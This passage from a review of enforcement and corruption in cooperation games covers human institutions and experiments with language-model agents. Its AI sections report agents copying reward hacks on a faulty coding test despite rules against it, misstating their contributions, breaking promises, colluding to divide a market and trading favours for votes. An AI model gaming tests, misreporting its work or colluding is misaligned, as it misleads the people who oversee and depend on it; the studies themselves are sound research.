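In the long-run calculation, the harsh outcome begins when a single payer can take over a population of peer punishers. In a population of 100, that payer is in another player's group of five in 4 of every 99 games, so the average loss to each peer punisher exceeds the payer's fee of 0.7 once the fine is above about 17. In a sample simulation where players experimented more often, a fine of 7 destabilized the fund, while cooperation largely survived with a fine of 0.7.

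Hybrid punishers avoid this trap because the fund has no reason to fine them. They also pay the fund's fee, whereas the peer punishers in Szolnoki and colleagues' grid models undermined the fund by not paying it. So peer punishment seems to protect a corruptible fund best when the punishers also pay their share.

The result depends on the assumption that offenders can bribe the fund but not their peers. But even if peers took bribes, a free rider facing four peer punishers would pay them 1.4 in total at the fund's price and end with 1.0, compared with 2 for contributing. The more important assumption may be that peers punish only free riders and contributors who leave punishment to others. This leaves out the antisocial punishment and revenge that caused much of the harm in the experiments with people. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that the fund produced no more cooperation than peer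 punishment alone, so their model doesn't explain why a group would set one up.

### Does corruption last?

The fund in that model can always be bribed. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) instead lets enforcers become honest or corrupt depending on which pays better. Two players each pay an umpire 0.2, then decide whether to spend 0.5 to give the other 1. An honest umpire fines free riders 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead.

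Two cooperators earn 0.3 each. A player who free rides on a cooperator ends with −1.2 under an honest umpire and 0.6 under a corrupt one, so free riding on a cooperator earns more than cooperating only when the umpire is corrupt. Players can pay 0.1 to find out whether the umpire is honest, and can refuse to play. Players and umpires both tend to copy those who earn more.

When nearly all umpires are honest, cooperators who check them lose 0.1 per game for little benefit, so checking dies out. A corrupt umpire then loses no clients and collects an occasional bribe, so corruption spreads, followed by free riding. After that, cooperators do better by checking, and they stop using corrupt umpires.

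If every umpire is corrupt, the population settles at 75% cooperators who check and 25% free riders who don't. A corrupt umpire earns something only when two of these free riders meet, for an average of 0.05 a game. An honest umpire would collect both fees in every game and earn 0.4. Umpires therefore become honest again, players stop checking, and the cycle starts again.

In a simulation with ten umpires, honest ones outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. Larger populations, more random experimentation or more expensive checks can replace the cycles with a steady level of corruption. With these numbers, honest umpires cannot recover if a check costs more than about 0.28, because too few cooperators would pay for one.

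But cheaper checks do not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues report very similar results for free checks when players rarely experiment, probably because checking still doesn't benefit cooperators while umpires are honest, so the habit can fade by chance. A rule requiring regular audits, even after years without a scandal, would address this weakness more directly than making checks cheaper.

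Recovery in the model depends on players being free to refuse to play. The researchers expect similar cycles with only one umpire, as long as that umpire responds to incentives and players can stay out of the game. If players had to play and pay the fee, a corrupt umpire would collect both fees and bribes, and players could not escape the corruption even if they knew about it. Players in the bribery game were in roughly this position.

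### Who guards the guardians?

If members cannot leave, somebody has to watch the enforcer. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture, is about this problem. It begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned that posting guards to watch a wife was useless because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Socrates' companion Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

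Economists often analyse a set of rules as a game in which players choose only among permitted moves. Hurwicz adds the forbidden moves, such as cheating or taking a bribe, and counts enforcement as successful when players do better by choosing a permitted move. Whoever makes the forbidden moves unprofitable can also take bribes and so needs a guard too, and the chain of guards seems to have no end. This resembles the regress of second-order punishment, but the problem here is whom to trust rather than who will bear the burden of enforcement.

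Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too pessimistic about whether anyone can guard the guardians. Some rules can be enforced by a device instead of an official, such as one that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction and have enough influence to keep others honest. Voters can also remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. Elections can therefore limit corruption as well as increase contributions, which rose among the Ugandan farmers when they had elected their enforcer.

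Hurwicz also describes a way to close the chain into a loop with only three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He adds that this works only if being watched actually makes a guard honest.

Collusion can defeat that condition. Suppose guard 1 steals the treasure and offers the others a share. Guard 2 has reason to report the theft only if guard 3 would report guard 2 for keeping quiet. Guard 3 has reason to do that only out of fear of guard 1, who is the thief. All three can therefore share the treasure safely. But the plan fails if guard 2 is incorruptible and reports the theft, or if guard 3 is incorruptible and would report guard 2 for keeping quiet. Mutual monitoring thus removes the need for an endless supply of guards, but it still requires at least one who won't collude.

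Hurwicz's lecture describes such collusion in an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Another layer of supervision only meant another person to pay. Higher judicial officials eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks they acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. So the final enforcer may not have to be virtuous if it gains more from exposing the others than from joining them.

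### Monitors who answer to the users

The people harmed by corruption usually have the strongest interest in exposing it. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for between 100 and more than 1,000 years. In all of them, the monitors used the resource themselves or answered to those who did. Rule-breakers faced graduated sanctions, small for an occasional offence and heavier for serious or repeated ones.

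The irrigation systems of eastern Spain are among Elinor Ostrom's best-documented cases. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers on two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve rules for sharing water, electing officials and fining offenders. Today, the farmers on each canal still elect a chief executive, called a syndic, who must own and farm land that the canal serves. The syndic appoints staff to patrol the canal and can lose the job if the farmers think the water is shared unfairly.

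The syndics of seven canals also sit as a court, which meets in public every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. Farmers can bring complaints to the court against one another, the patrols or a syndic. The syndic of the canal involved does not take part in the decision.

The farmers can watch one another with little effort. In normal dry conditions, water reaches the farms along a channel in a fixed order, and each farmer may take as much as the crops need. Those next in line wait near their gates to avoid missing their turn, and from there they can see what the farmers ahead of them are doing. Ostrom adds that by monitoring, farmers learn whether others are obeying the rules, which matters to anyone who is willing to obey only if most others do. Both points help explain why these farmers did not all leave monitoring to someone else.

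Records of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby system with a similar structure. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that the roughly 1,000 irrigators had 25,000 chances a year to steal water, which puts the recorded rate of theft at 0.8%.

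The fines were a few pennies at most, far below the legal maximum, even though the syndic kept two thirds of each fine and the accuser received the other third, so both had a reason to want large fines. Alam and Rai's experiment suggests that such payments should undermine cooperation. Ostrom's account suggests that the syndic was restrained because farmers could remove officials who treated them badly, and because a harsh fine could turn a normally law-abiding farmer against the system. In a drought, a single theft of water might save a season's crop, and other farmers knew they could face the same temptation.

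Few farmers used accusations to harass one another. The main exception in 1486 was a farmer who made 5 accusations of theft and faced 13. Ten of those 18 cases were between members of two families.

These arrangements also made collusion difficult. Even if a farmer bribed a guard, any neighbour waiting for the same water could bring a case and collect a third of the fine. Like Abdallah and colleagues' hybrid punishers, the farmers supported a common enforcer and also acted against offenders themselves, but they did so by making accusations and left the penalty to an official.

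Some Japanese mountain villages allowed guards to demand cash and sake from trespassers and keep them. Villagers considered this payment a proper part of the penalty, although it resembled a bribe. Trespassers who paid the guards still lost their illegal harvest to the village and had to pay a fine to get their tools and horses back.

The Castellón records are weak evidence on bribery, since a guard who took money to ignore a theft would not have recorded it. Ostrom notes that even if thefts were four times as common as recorded, the rate would be only about 3%, but nobody knows how many offences the guards missed or concealed. She also chose these communities because they had lasted, so the features they share may not explain why they lasted. Their members could also watch the water directly. In a digital market where only the operator holds the transaction records, users would need access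 to those records to monitor the operator in the same way.

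## Do AI agents punish each other, and does it help?

Language-model agents are often willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish others, but in most experiments this has not made groups more cooperative. In several, agents contributed less when they could punish. But those experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and a study of a newer model, *Avalon-M1* (2026), found a large benefit.

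### Will an agent pay to punish?

The simplest tests give a model a single decision. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used two games in which one player fails to cooperate and the model can give up some of its own points to penalize that player. The model is either the victim or an unaffected bystander. The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials.

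| Model | Punished as the victim | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o punished far more often on behalf of others than when it was the victim, the opposite of what a desire for revenge would produce. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than the non-reasoning ones, both as victims and as bystanders. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished less as victims but more as bystanders, so reasoning does not always make a model less willing to punish.

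*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,017 people as bystanders in a game. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, and the bystander could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as punishment required more points.

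The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment depended mostly on whether a split was equal, rather than on how unequal it was. They punished much more after a split of 16 to 14 than after an equal one, but hardly more after 20 to 10 than after 16 to 14. The price of punishing also affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to the price more like people did.

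The punishment was this severe partly because everyone had to report their emotions before deciding. In a second experiment, this step increased punishment, with a larger increase in three of the four models than in people.

Neither of these studies tests the second-order free-rider problem, because only one player could punish. When agents write the rules, they seem to leave punishment to a central authority. The deliberating agents in *Internal vs. External* never proposed peer punishment, but they did propose other penalties for the simulation itself or an overseer to apply.

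### Groups that can choose to have sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose one of the two groups and played a public goods game there. Each agent had 20 tokens, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6.

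Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target 1. Agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round. The researchers ran each model five times between January and March 2025, except o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini, which they ran once each.

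| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
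| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed as much as people did, but they relied on rewards, whereas people relied on punishment. Every model rewarded more often than it punished.

Even a little punishment lowered earnings considerably. If nobody punishes, agents earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token they contribute, because rewards only move tokens from one member to another. Without punishment, Llama agents would have earned about 51.2 tokens a round. They earned 46.8, so punishment destroyed about 4.4 tokens per agent, more than a third of what their contributions created. GPT-4o agents contributed 5 tokens less than Llama agents but almost never punished, and they earned the most. At the highest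 reasoning setting, o3-mini agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

The paper concludes that reasoning makes models free ride, and o1-mini's behavior fits that conclusion. But o3-mini contributed more at each higher reasoning setting, though the result for the highest setting comes from a single run. The experiment also cannot show how much effect the sanctions had, because the more cooperative models may have been more likely to join the group that used them.

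Each of these groups used a single model, but an AI agent economy will mix models. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 agents together for ten rounds without punishment. In groups with two of each, the GPT-4o agents began by cooperating 95% of the time, but the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by free riding on them, which leads many people to punish.

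### What changes when agents can punish

To isolate the effect of punishment, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the same game with and without it in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. The models were open and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the newest came from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. Four agents played ten rounds with the Zurich numbers, and each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 from the agent it punished.

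In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish lowered last-round contributions, by up to 53% of an agent's tokens. Across 11 models, the more a model spent on punishment, the more its contributions tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.84). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

The models that punished spent a median of 2.5 tokens per agent per round on punishment. At that rate, each agent also loses an average of 7.5 tokens to punishment by others. The total of 10 tokens is most of the 12 that each agent gains when everyone contributes instead of free riding.

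Many of these agents also had little need for punishment. People usually contribute less over time when there is no punishment, but seven of the 11 models contributed more over the ten rounds. Without punishment, five models contributed at least 89% of their tokens in the last round, so punishment could lower their contributions but could not raise them much.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a similar game played by six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024. A lack of room for improvement does not explain the results. The table shows the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens, and how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

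| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every model size. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model mainly punished low contributors, as people usually do, but its contributions did not rise either.

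Revenge explains much of the antisocial punishment among people, but there is little sign of it among these agents. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the bias against high contributors was already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

The smaller models may have ignored fines because they reacted only weakly to other players. Teo told agents how much the others were contributing and asked for their own contribution. For each extra token the others contributed, the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters added between 0.12 and 0.34 tokens. The largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70, about the same as people who match others' contributions. But even this model did not usually contribute less when told it was playing the final round.

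Both studies also show that wording can affect cooperation more than punishment does. Teo's 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens when the instructions used the word "punishment" for the penalty and 5.9 when they used "points", a gap more than twice the effect of adding punishment to the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in the instructions for a different game, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Teo also warns that the bias against high contributors changed with the wording, and that the software recorded unreadable answers as decisions not to punish.

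One remedy is to run many versions of the same game. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) runs Fehr and Gächter's game with four models and 268 configurations, and checks how much the estimated effects depend on the wording and position of the rules.

### Evidence that punishment can work

*Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on rewards for a whole group. The researchers tested a smaller version in a public goods game at several points during training. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of the agents' tokens after 100 training steps, fell to 31% after 150 and then partly recovered. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

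This resembles the human pattern, although the higher contributions do not show that the groups earned more. A model trained on group rewards may also behave differently from models trained to serve individual users.

The difference from the earlier results may come from how well a model responds to incentives. In a bargaining game, Bin Tareaf gave agents 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they should have turned down anything lower. Only one of the 12 models consistently did so, and it was the only one trained to reason. A model that can make this comparison is more likely to respond to the threat of a fine, as *From Firms to Computation* predicts. But it may also work out that it earns more by leaving punishment to others, which would fit o1's lower willingness to punish. Better reasoning could therefore make peer punishment more effective but agents less willing to punish.

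Agreement on a rule may also matter. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents share a simulated fishery for up to 50 rounds. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Agents could pay to punish one another, but without a common rule or any way to learn from others' results, their fisheries lasted 16.2 rounds on average. When the agents voted on a common rule each round, the average rose to 27.1.

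Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in tests with simple programs that followed fixed rules, and cooperation among those programs then fell rapidly. Their results for language models show the value of a shared rule rather than of punishment. This is consistent with Alsobay and colleagues' finding that, among people, chat did more than any other feature to make punishment worthwhile.

### Do agents correct each other on an open network?

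Outside experiments, agents can criticize one another while giving up almost nothing. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of the posts as ones that might lead other agents to act, based on keywords such as "run", "must" and "how to".

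Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another. But their keywords also match harmless instructions, and they had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments and found no evidence that agents enforced norms. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. Agents also rarely used downvotes, the platform's simplest penalty. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

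These findings are compatible, because agents can write warnings that the offender never reads. An author might read a reply without answering it, but this was probably uncommon, because the checklist that Moltbook agents download and follow every half hour did not include checking for replies until about 1 March, near the end of the study period. Warnings may still have helped other readers.

The platform's own limits had a much clearer effect. When Moltbook capped the activity of new agents, their actions on the first day fell by 88%. Advice to upvote good posts did little. Even after the platform added it to the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. So just telling agents to police one another may achieve little.

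### Copying a cheat that others rejected

Penalties are also supposed to discourage onlookers from copying an offence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Agents wrote code for problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

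Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated in several of the experiments.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 68% |
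| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

Agents came closest to seeing a punishment when they read in the audit note that a teammate had cheated and been penalized. More than two thirds of them copied the cheat anyway.

Rejection may have protected so little because agents had nothing to lose by cheating. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so the automatic check rejected honest work too. Agents could still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, and copying it risked nothing worse than another rejection. These experiments are better evidence about catching cheats than about fining them, because Vaid did not penalize the agents who copied.

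Warnings worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. In one experiment, a teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the system had accepted the code. Without a warning in the team's chat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning, 12 did, and with two, 2 did. In another experiment, where the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Replies like those on Moltbook could therefore be useful if other agents read them before acting.

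Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it is risky to assume that one developer's models will always resist cheating.

### Which failures are human and which are new?

Several of these failures also occur among people. Groups in Zurich lost money at first because they punished so heavily, and students in many cities punished contributors. People also tend to contribute less when they see others free riding, much as agents copied cheating they saw in the record.

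The fall in contributions is harder to match in human experiments. The option to punish did not significantly lower contributions in any of the cities Herrmann and colleagues compared. The second-order free-rider problem predicts too little punishment, but most of Bin Tareaf's models punished too much.

A ban on retaliation could reduce the punishment of contributors among people, but it would do little to stop agents that punish contributors without wanting revenge. Raising the price of punishment may also restrain agents less than people, since the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment were less sensitive to it. A fixed limit on how much an agent can take from another would be more reliable.

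Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Requiring several members to agree on a punishment protects contributors only if the members make their errors independently, as they do in van Miltenburg and colleagues' game. If three agents run on the same model and always make the same error, the rule gives no protection. Groups of agents would need to use different models, or information from different sources, to benefit from it.

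The sensitivity to small changes in wording is also a problem for market operators, because a penalty that works with one model and set of instructions may fail after the developer updates the model or a trader rewrites the instructions. Operators would have to retest their penalties after such changes, and they may not know when the changes happen.

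## How do AI agents behave under a designated enforcer, and as one?

A single enforcer could avoid the misdirected and excessive fines seen among AI peers if the other agents respond to the threat and the enforcer uses its power for the group. In the first experiments, agents mostly complied with an enforcer that could penalize them, but agents that held power often used it for their own benefit.

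### Five agents and a manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, made one of the five agents in a public goods game a manager, who also contributed. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and got back 0.32 for every token in the pot. The manager saw what each agent gave, while the others saw only the total. The manager could then spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on fines took 3 from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gave another agent 3. Games lasted 20 rounds, and the team ran each condition two to five times.

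Without a manager or any communication, Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of their turns, and Qwen Plus agents never contributed. With a manager, Grok 3 agents contributed in every turn and Qwen Plus agents in 56–76% of turns. These rates count any contribution above zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without a manager while giving only half its tokens.

The comparison makes the manager's effect look larger than it was, because agents in the groups with a manager could also send messages. With messages and no manager, Grok agents contributed in 95% of turns and gave 19 tokens on average, and Qwen agents contributed in 62%. Adding a manager therefore raised Grok's contribution rate by about 5 percentage points. For Qwen, the effect ranged from a 6-point decrease to a 14-point increase.

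Even these differences may be due to chance, since groups with no manager and no messages behaved very differently in two separate experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of turns in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64% and 97%.

Qwen agents also kept making false promises under a manager. In 13–33% of cases, they gave a clearly different amount from what they had promised. Only the manager could check this, because the other workers saw only the total.

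Seyedin and colleagues report that permanent managers worked best, followed by elected managers and then managers who rotated every round. But the differences in earnings were small. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 302 tokens under a permanent manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 under rotation.

### Mixed groups and managers from another model

Mixed groups give cleaner evidence of a manager's effect, because their agents could talk whether or not they had one. There were six groups of five agents, each leaving out one of the six models. With an elected manager, agents in every group contributed in 99–100% of turns. Without a manager, the rate was 99.5% in the group that left out Qwen, but between 80.5% and 90% in the other five. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok but no manager, those two agents were giving almost nothing by the last round.

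The paper concludes that peers can keep one free rider contributing, but not two. Consistent with this, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent contributed in 99.5% of turns without a manager. But Qwen was also the only habitual free rider in the mixed group that left out Grok, and that group's contribution rate fell to 85.5%. The identity of the peers may therefore matter as much as the number of free riders.

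In other runs, a manager running on one model oversaw four workers running on another. Qwen workers contributed in 91–95% of turns under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, well above their rate under a Qwen manager. They gave an average of 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. Claude workers gave 19.9 tokens under a Grok manager but only 10.0 under a Qwen manager.

Seyedin and colleagues infer that a worker's own model determines whether it cooperates, and that the manager affects only how much it gives. The Qwen results suggest that the manager affects both. No group combined four Qwen agents with a Claude or Grok agent that had no powers, so the workers may have responded more to the manager's messages and example than to its power to fine.

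### Paid managers, private offers and elections

In groups with elections, agents voted for a manager every five rounds. Candidates gave speeches and could send private offers to individual voters. The study compared unpaid managers with managers paid 5 tokens a round. A separate test compared public fines with anonymous ones, where the target saw only that it had lost tokens. The table shows private offers per 100 agent turns and the share of messages in which an agent misstated its contribution.

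| Model | Offers, unpaid post | Offers, paid post | Misstatements, public fines | Misstatements, anonymous fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% |

Most of these models campaigned harder for the post when it was worth more. Three models that had made no offers started making them once the post's holder was paid, and Qwen more than doubled its rate of offers. When the post instead cost its holder 3 tokens a round, agents made fewer offers.

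The number of corrupt offers is harder to determine. In one message that the study counts as a deal, a Claude agent promised to reward cooperative agents and asked for a vote, which is an ordinary campaign pledge. An AI classifier sorted many of the messages, and the team had not checked its categories against human judgement. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

The evidence on anonymous fines is weaker. Most of the models were slightly less honest when nobody had to justify a fine in public, but a few more runs could change that result. Each condition had at most 500 agent turns, so a 2% rate is at most ten messages. Agents could also guess who had fined them, because only the manager could issue fines.

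Elections almost never changed the manager. Groups made up of a single model kept their manager in all 27 votes, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, with Claude and Grok taking the post from each other. Agents who opposed the manager usually split their votes among several challengers, so the manager won with fewer than half the votes.

Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of elections to hold managers to account. But voters in a group of identical models gain nothing by replacing the manager with a copy of itself, and voters in mixed groups had little reason to switch because their groups were already contributing in nearly every turn. A fairer test would give voters a manager that fined contributors or ignored free riders, and see whether they removed it.

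Agents seem able to choose good leaders when candidates differ. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. Candidates with assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, proposed harvesting policies. The elected leader set the group's policy but could not fine anyone. Voters mostly chose candidates who favoured the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

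Groups with elections harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and 17% more than groups with a permanent leader. The second figure averages over good and bad permanent leaders. In eight-agent groups running on GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful, a permanent leader who favoured the group did better (221 units) than elected leaders (179), while a permanent competitive leader did much worse (101). Elections therefore helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Some of the gain over leaderless groups may have come from the altruistic candidates, who harvested very little.

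### An enforcer that follows fixed rules

A conventional program can also act as the enforcer, which removes the risk that the enforcer will campaign for the post or trade favours. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested such a program in a market with two firms, each run by a language model. Both firms sell the same two products and decide each round how much of each to make, a setup economists call Cournot competition. One firm makes the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

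The firms cannot talk, but they can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product. In the earlier experiment that this one replicates, the price of a product was

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

where *Q* is the total quantity both firms make. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and earns $1,800. Collusion is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm.

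A penalty of size *S*, imposed with probability *p*, deters collusion if *pS* is at least as large as this gain. The program's lowest fine is 35% of a firm's profit for the round, or $630 for a colluding firm in this example. This deters collusion if the firm expects a fine at least 56% of the time. The next fine is 75%, or $1,350, which deters collusion if the chance of a fine is at least 26%.

The program works in five steps:

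1. Before the first round, it publishes a file that lists the penalties and the conditions for each.
2. Each round, a detector checks the firms' public output for four warning signs: both firms changing output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
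3. If the output crosses those thresholds, the detector opens a case. A second component checks which penalty the published rules allow.
4. The firm first receives a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program suspends it from the market for several rounds.
5. Both firms receive a notice of their own status, the other firm's status and how to recover. Two rounds of good conduct earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level.

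The program records every action in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market that had no rules and one where the prompt banned collusion but nobody enforced the ban. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialized and dominated products than competing firms would.

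| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average collusion score for all three models and all three pairs. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the score between Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it between GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

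The firms gave up much of their collusion only after being fined; the threat of penalties alone was not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines (almost five per run) and 12 suspensions.

Some of the improvement may have come from advice rather than fines. The notices told firms to diversify across products, and diversifying improves the collusion score. No firms received the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Firms could also diversify and still keep prices high by making less of both products, which the score would not count as collusion.

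Fixed rules can also become harmful when conditions change, and an enforcer that agents reliably obey will make them follow those rules anyway. *Internal vs. External* applied its evolved rules, including the one on punishment, to a game where each token contributed returned only 0.75 tokens to the whole group. Agents kept contributing and did worse than agents without any rules.

A market may not need to punish offences that it can make impossible. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements, including peer sanctions and a version of the Cournot program, in a market of 18 agents that bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Mediation worked best. It let agents hand a trade to a neutral program, which either carried it out for both sides or cancelled it. Agents that the researchers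 had optimized to disrupt the market cut honest agents' earnings by at most 13.3%. Mediation can secure the delivery of goods, but it cannot stop two sellers from independently keeping prices high.

### When one agent can take the shared pool

An enforcer needs power over others, which it may use to enrich itself. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied this temptation by giving one of four agents more power over a shared pool of $120. That agent could not punish anyone, so the study covers the use of power but not enforcement.

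In each of 12 rounds, agents could take up to $30 from the pool. Whatever they left doubled, up to $120, but if they left less than $12, the pool was gone for good. Borah ran four versions of the game with 11 models, five times each.

| Version | Powers of the fourth agent | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Moves last, can take up to $30 | 36 of 55 |
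| King | Moves last, can take everything left | 15 of 55 |
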